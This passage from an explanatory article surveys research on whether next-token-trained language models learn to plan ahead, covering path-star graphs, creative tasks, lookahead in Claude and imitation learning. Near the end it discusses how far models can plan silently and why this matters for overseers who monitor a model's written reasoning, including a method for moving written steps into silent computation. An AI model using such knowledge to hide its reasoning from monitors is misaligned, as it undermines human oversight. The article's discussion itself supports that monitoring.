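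A model may still be able to learn an exposed task. Decoders could learn the puzzle when each arm's edges were in order, and a pretrained Llama model with three billion parameters learned two small versions from the original data. The checklist helps find the tokens worth testing.

| Task | Early token depends on later ones | Later tokens become easy | No steps before the early token | No easier versions in the data |
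|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original path-star task | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Long addition, leading digit first | yes, through carries | only slightly | yes | no, short sums are common |
| Story with a planned twist | yes | partly | usually | unclear |
| Answer after a worked solution | no | yes, by the intended method | no | no |

### Stories with a planned twist

In the double-agent story described earlier, the writer has to know the backstory before writing Bob's attack on Alex. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that a model trained on such stories never learns to plan the backstory in advance, because it can deduce the resolution from the backstory once the text has revealed it.

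The early event clearly depends on the later ones, but it is less clear that knowing the early event makes the later ones easy to predict. If Bob is a double agent, he is more likely to have lost on purpose, but that doesn't establish that he did or which secrets he passes on. The resolution would therefore keep some of its loss, unlike the easy tokens in a path-star graph, and the model could still learn something about the attack from it.

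The steps may also appear earlier in the text than the conjecture assumes, since a plot summary or a planted hint can reveal the twist before the attack. Jokes and fables are easier versions of the task because they also set up their endings in advance, but nobody has shown that learning from them helps a model plan a novel.

Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test the conjecture, and they write that doing so would not be straightforward. One difficulty is that a story has no single correct first event. A model may have a high loss on the attack because many other conflicts would have fit just as well, and there is no chance level like 1/d to compare the loss with. One possible test is to train two models on the same stories but leave the resolutions out of the loss for one of them. If a model learns nothing about the earlier events from predicting the resolutions, both models should predict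 those events equally well.

### Originality on open-ended tasks

The closest evidence comes from artificial tasks with many right answers. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, designed four such tasks as simple models of creative work. In one, Sibling Discovery, a hidden graph has five parents with 500 children each. Every training example names two children and then their shared parent, and the model has to produce new examples like these. The researchers compare the task to writing a pun, where the punchline comes last but has to be chosen first.

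The score is the share of generated examples that are valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. For example, if three of eight outputs are invalid, two copy the training data and one repeats another output, the score is 2/8, or 25%.

The researchers fine-tuned Gemma, a Google language model with two billion parameters, on 50,000 of about 1.25 million possible examples. They used either the next-token loss alone or an equal mix of next-token and teacherless losses. The mix raised the score nearly fivefold on Sibling Discovery and on a similar task about triangles. Next-token models failed mostly because they repeated their training data.

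Nagarajan and colleagues explain the gap with a counting argument. A model that internally picks the parent first only has to learn which children belong to each parent, a total of 2,500 parent–child links. A next-token model can instead infer the parent from the two children already revealed, so predicting the parent no longer trains it to plan. It then has to learn which second child can follow each first child, a total of about 1.25 million pairs.

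This count assumes that the model learns each pair separately. A network could predict pairs it had never seen if it gave siblings similar embeddings, as the models that memorised a path-star graph did for nodes on the same arm.

Token order is also only part of the explanation. Putting the parent first helped next-token training, but it still scored far below teacherless training with the parent last. The benefit of teacherless training also depended on the model. It was small or absent in an 86-million-parameter GPT-2 model, although a diffusion model of similar size scored up to five times as high as that GPT-2 model did with next-token training.

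Nagarajan and colleagues distinguish this result from the complete failure on path-star graphs. In their experiments, next-token models do learn the tasks but need more data, and the researchers expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows. This inefficiency may be the more realistic concern for large language models. It would also be harder to notice, because the outputs would be valid but less original.

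The researchers also fine-tuned GPT models on ordinary text, training them to summarise news articles. On one of the two datasets, teacherless training led larger models to write slightly more varied summaries of the same quality. Smaller models showed no gain, and on the other dataset the gain was not always noticeable. Summaries leave little room for invention, so this is a weak test of what would happen with stories.

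### How far models plan without writing

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested the hard decision directly in models of very different sizes in *The Depth Ceiling*. They used path-star graphs but trained the models to predict only the first node after the start, so there was nothing to copy. They count the nodes after the start as planning steps, so an arm of five nodes in the G(d, l) notation takes four steps.

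Each training run used graphs of a single size, with two, three, four, five or ten arms. The researchers credited a model with a given number of steps if it clearly beat chance for at least one number of arms. They started at three steps and made the arms longer until the model failed.

| Model | Training graphs per run | Most steps learned | Runs that failed at that number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
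| Small transformer trained from scratch | 100,000 | 3 | ten arms |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 10,000 | 3 | none |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion parameters | 10,000 | 4 | two arms |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | 2,000 | 4 | none |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion parameters | 2,000 | 5 | two, three and ten arms |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | four arms |

Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, so they turned off its written reasoning and put solved examples in the prompt. The model beat chance at up to seven steps, but its answers were already unreliable at six. Newer models may do better.

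The small transformer's success is compatible with the complete failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported, although Xu and colleagues present the two results as contrary. The shortest arms in the 2024 paper take four steps, and the small transformer also failed at four steps. Adding layers, up to four times the original depth, did not help.

The exact limits for the larger models are less certain. GPT-4o had only 100 training examples and learned five-step graphs with five and ten arms but not with four. Qwen 3 also learned graphs with four and five arms but failed on those with two or three. More arms shouldn't make the choice easier, so luck in individual runs probably affected these results. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise the limits, but they doubt it would be enough, because models went from near-perfect scores to guessing when the arms were one step longer.

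Some models could carry out longer searches than they could learn directly. After training on five-step graphs, the best models beat chance on graphs with up to eight steps, although training directly on six to eight steps had produced only chance accuracy. When they made mistakes on longer arms, they often chose another node from the correct arm. On the path 4 8 2 7 11 12, such a model might answer 2 instead of 8, as if it had traced the path back from the goal but stopped one node too soon.

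Saparov and colleagues' small transformers learned much deeper searches when their training data mixed easy and hard examples. The limit in *The Depth Ceiling* therefore comes mostly from training with one label per example and arms of a single length. It shows how hard the difficult token is to learn under those conditions, but it doesn't measure the Clever Hans cheat, which can occur only when later tokens also have labels.

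### Evidence of lookahead in language models

Predicting ordinary text sometimes requires looking ahead. In a discussion of *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a summary of research at the AI company Anthropic, one of the researchers describes asking its model Claude what you call someone who studies the stars. To begin the answer with "An" instead of "A", Claude has to predict that the next word will be "astronomer". Seeing "An" doesn't make "astronomer" trivial to predict, though, so a model still learns something from being trained on the noun. English text contains many examples of the same choice.

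Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans further ahead when it writes rhyming verse. The model internally represents possible rhyme words before it starts a line. In one couplet, the first line ended in "grab it", and the model represented "rabbit" as a possible ending before it wrote the second. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". This is good evidence of planning, because suppressing the representation also changed the words that led up to the rhyme.

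However, the model can plan the rhyme without a long chain of look-ups, because the prompt already contains the sound to match. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also trained further after next-token prediction, and the study does not establish at which stage it learned to plan.

Other studies measured how much models prepare for later tokens in general, which is called pre-caching. Wu and colleagues point out that a model's internal state could contain information about future words even without pre-caching, because the features it needs for the next token may also happen to be useful later. They call this explanation breadcrumbs.

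One experiment compared GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters, trained on web text with and without the gradient from later losses to earlier positions. Blocking that gradient raised the loss from 3.28 to 3.40. A model that could not use any information from earlier positions had a loss of 5.33. So pre-caching accounted for only about 6% of the benefit of earlier context, and breadcrumbs seem to explain most of the rest. In a second experiment, with pretrained Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, pre-caching mattered more in larger models.

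In ordinary text, then, later labels evidently still train some of the earlier computation, and more of it in larger models.

Rofin and colleagues looked for the same effect in Gemma 2, a pretrained model with two billion parameters. They switched off one learned feature at a time and compared how much the next prediction and later ones changed. They also trained a simple linear map to predict tokens further ahead from the model's internal state. The map relied less on features that mainly influenced later predictions than on those that mainly influenced the next one. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs over planning, but the result is an average over ordinary text, so an occasional planned rhyme would barely affect it.

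The same distinction applies to the 2023 study *Future Lens*, in which researchers could predict two or three tokens ahead from a single internal state of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. That state contains information about later tokens, but breadcrumbs could have put it there without any planning. The result is therefore not proof that transformers build multi-step plans, although Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025) call it that in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*.

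### Where the missing steps may come from

Varied training text can include easier versions of a hard decision. The web contains short arguments as well as long ones, and it often presents the same content in different orders. A news report, for example, may give the outcome before the causes. A model that learns to connect an outcome with its causes in one order may be able to use the connection in the other. Many developers also use multi-token prediction, which trains the model to predict later tokens as well as the next one from each position.

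*The Depth Ceiling* offers some evidence that pretraining helps. Without any examples, GPT-5.4 nearly solved three-step graphs, and GPT-4o did far better than chance. After fine-tuning on only 100 graphs, GPT-4o could solve five-step graphs, whereas the small transformer had not learned to solve four-step graphs from 100,000. GPT-4o must have learned much of the method in its earlier training. Pretraining isn't always enough, since GPT-2 Large was also pretrained and still did no better than chance on arms of five nodes.

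Written reasoning helps more directly because it splits one long search into many short ones. Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path backward from the goal before answering, and the models solved 20-step graphs after 20 training updates. This training works when the data contain suitable steps, or when the model already writes useful steps often enough for reinforcement learning to reward them.

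Success with written reasoning does not show that a model has learned to choose the first node after the start without it. Suppose the model first writes 12 11 7 2 8 and then answers 4 8 2 7 11 12. It only has to copy the 8 in its answer from its reasoning. The correct answer shows that the model can follow one edge at a time. Testing whether it can make the choice without written reasoning requires turning reasoning off and asking for that node immediately.

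A model can sometimes learn to work through steps silently after first learning to write them out. Xu and colleagues trained the small transformer to write out its steps, then gradually removed them. It reached perfect accuracy on six-step graphs with two arms, twice as many steps as it had learned when trained on the answer alone. The method did not fully scale to more complex graphs.

For many uses, a model may not need to make the decision silently, since it can reason in writing, try a route, notice that it fails and back up. Silent planning matters more when the model has to answer at once. It also matters to people who monitor a model by reading its reasoning, because a model that can't plan many steps silently has to write complex plans where an overseer can read them. Xu and colleagues see their result as support for this kind of monitoring, provided that similar limits hold outside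 graph puzzles.

### Copying the previous action in imitation learning

Imitation learning has a well-documented problem that resembles the Clever Hans cheat. A driving policy learns to predict a human driver's next action from camera images and sometimes also from the driver's recent actions. Suppose the driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the software records ten actions per second. A policy that always repeats the previous action predicts 299 of those 300 actions correctly, missing only the one where the driver sets off, but a car controlled by that policy might never set off.

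De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine describe this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). They cite driving experiments in which policies given information about the recent past predicted a human's actions better but drove worse. They also altered several Atari games to show the player's previous action on screen. Policies trained on the altered screens played worse than those trained on the originals.

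In both cases, training supplies a correct earlier output that makes most later ones easy to predict, and the average score looks good even though the model fails at the few moments that require a decision. But the information the driver needs is usually visible in the current image, so a policy that can't see past actions can learn to respond to the green light. Removing the later path tokens from the training loss doesn't help in the same way, because predicting the hard token still requires a long search.

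The driving policy also errs by copying its own earlier mistakes, so having an expert label the situations that result can help. On a path-star graph, by contrast, the model makes its wrong choice before it has made any mistake to copy, and every training example already includes the correct label for that choice.
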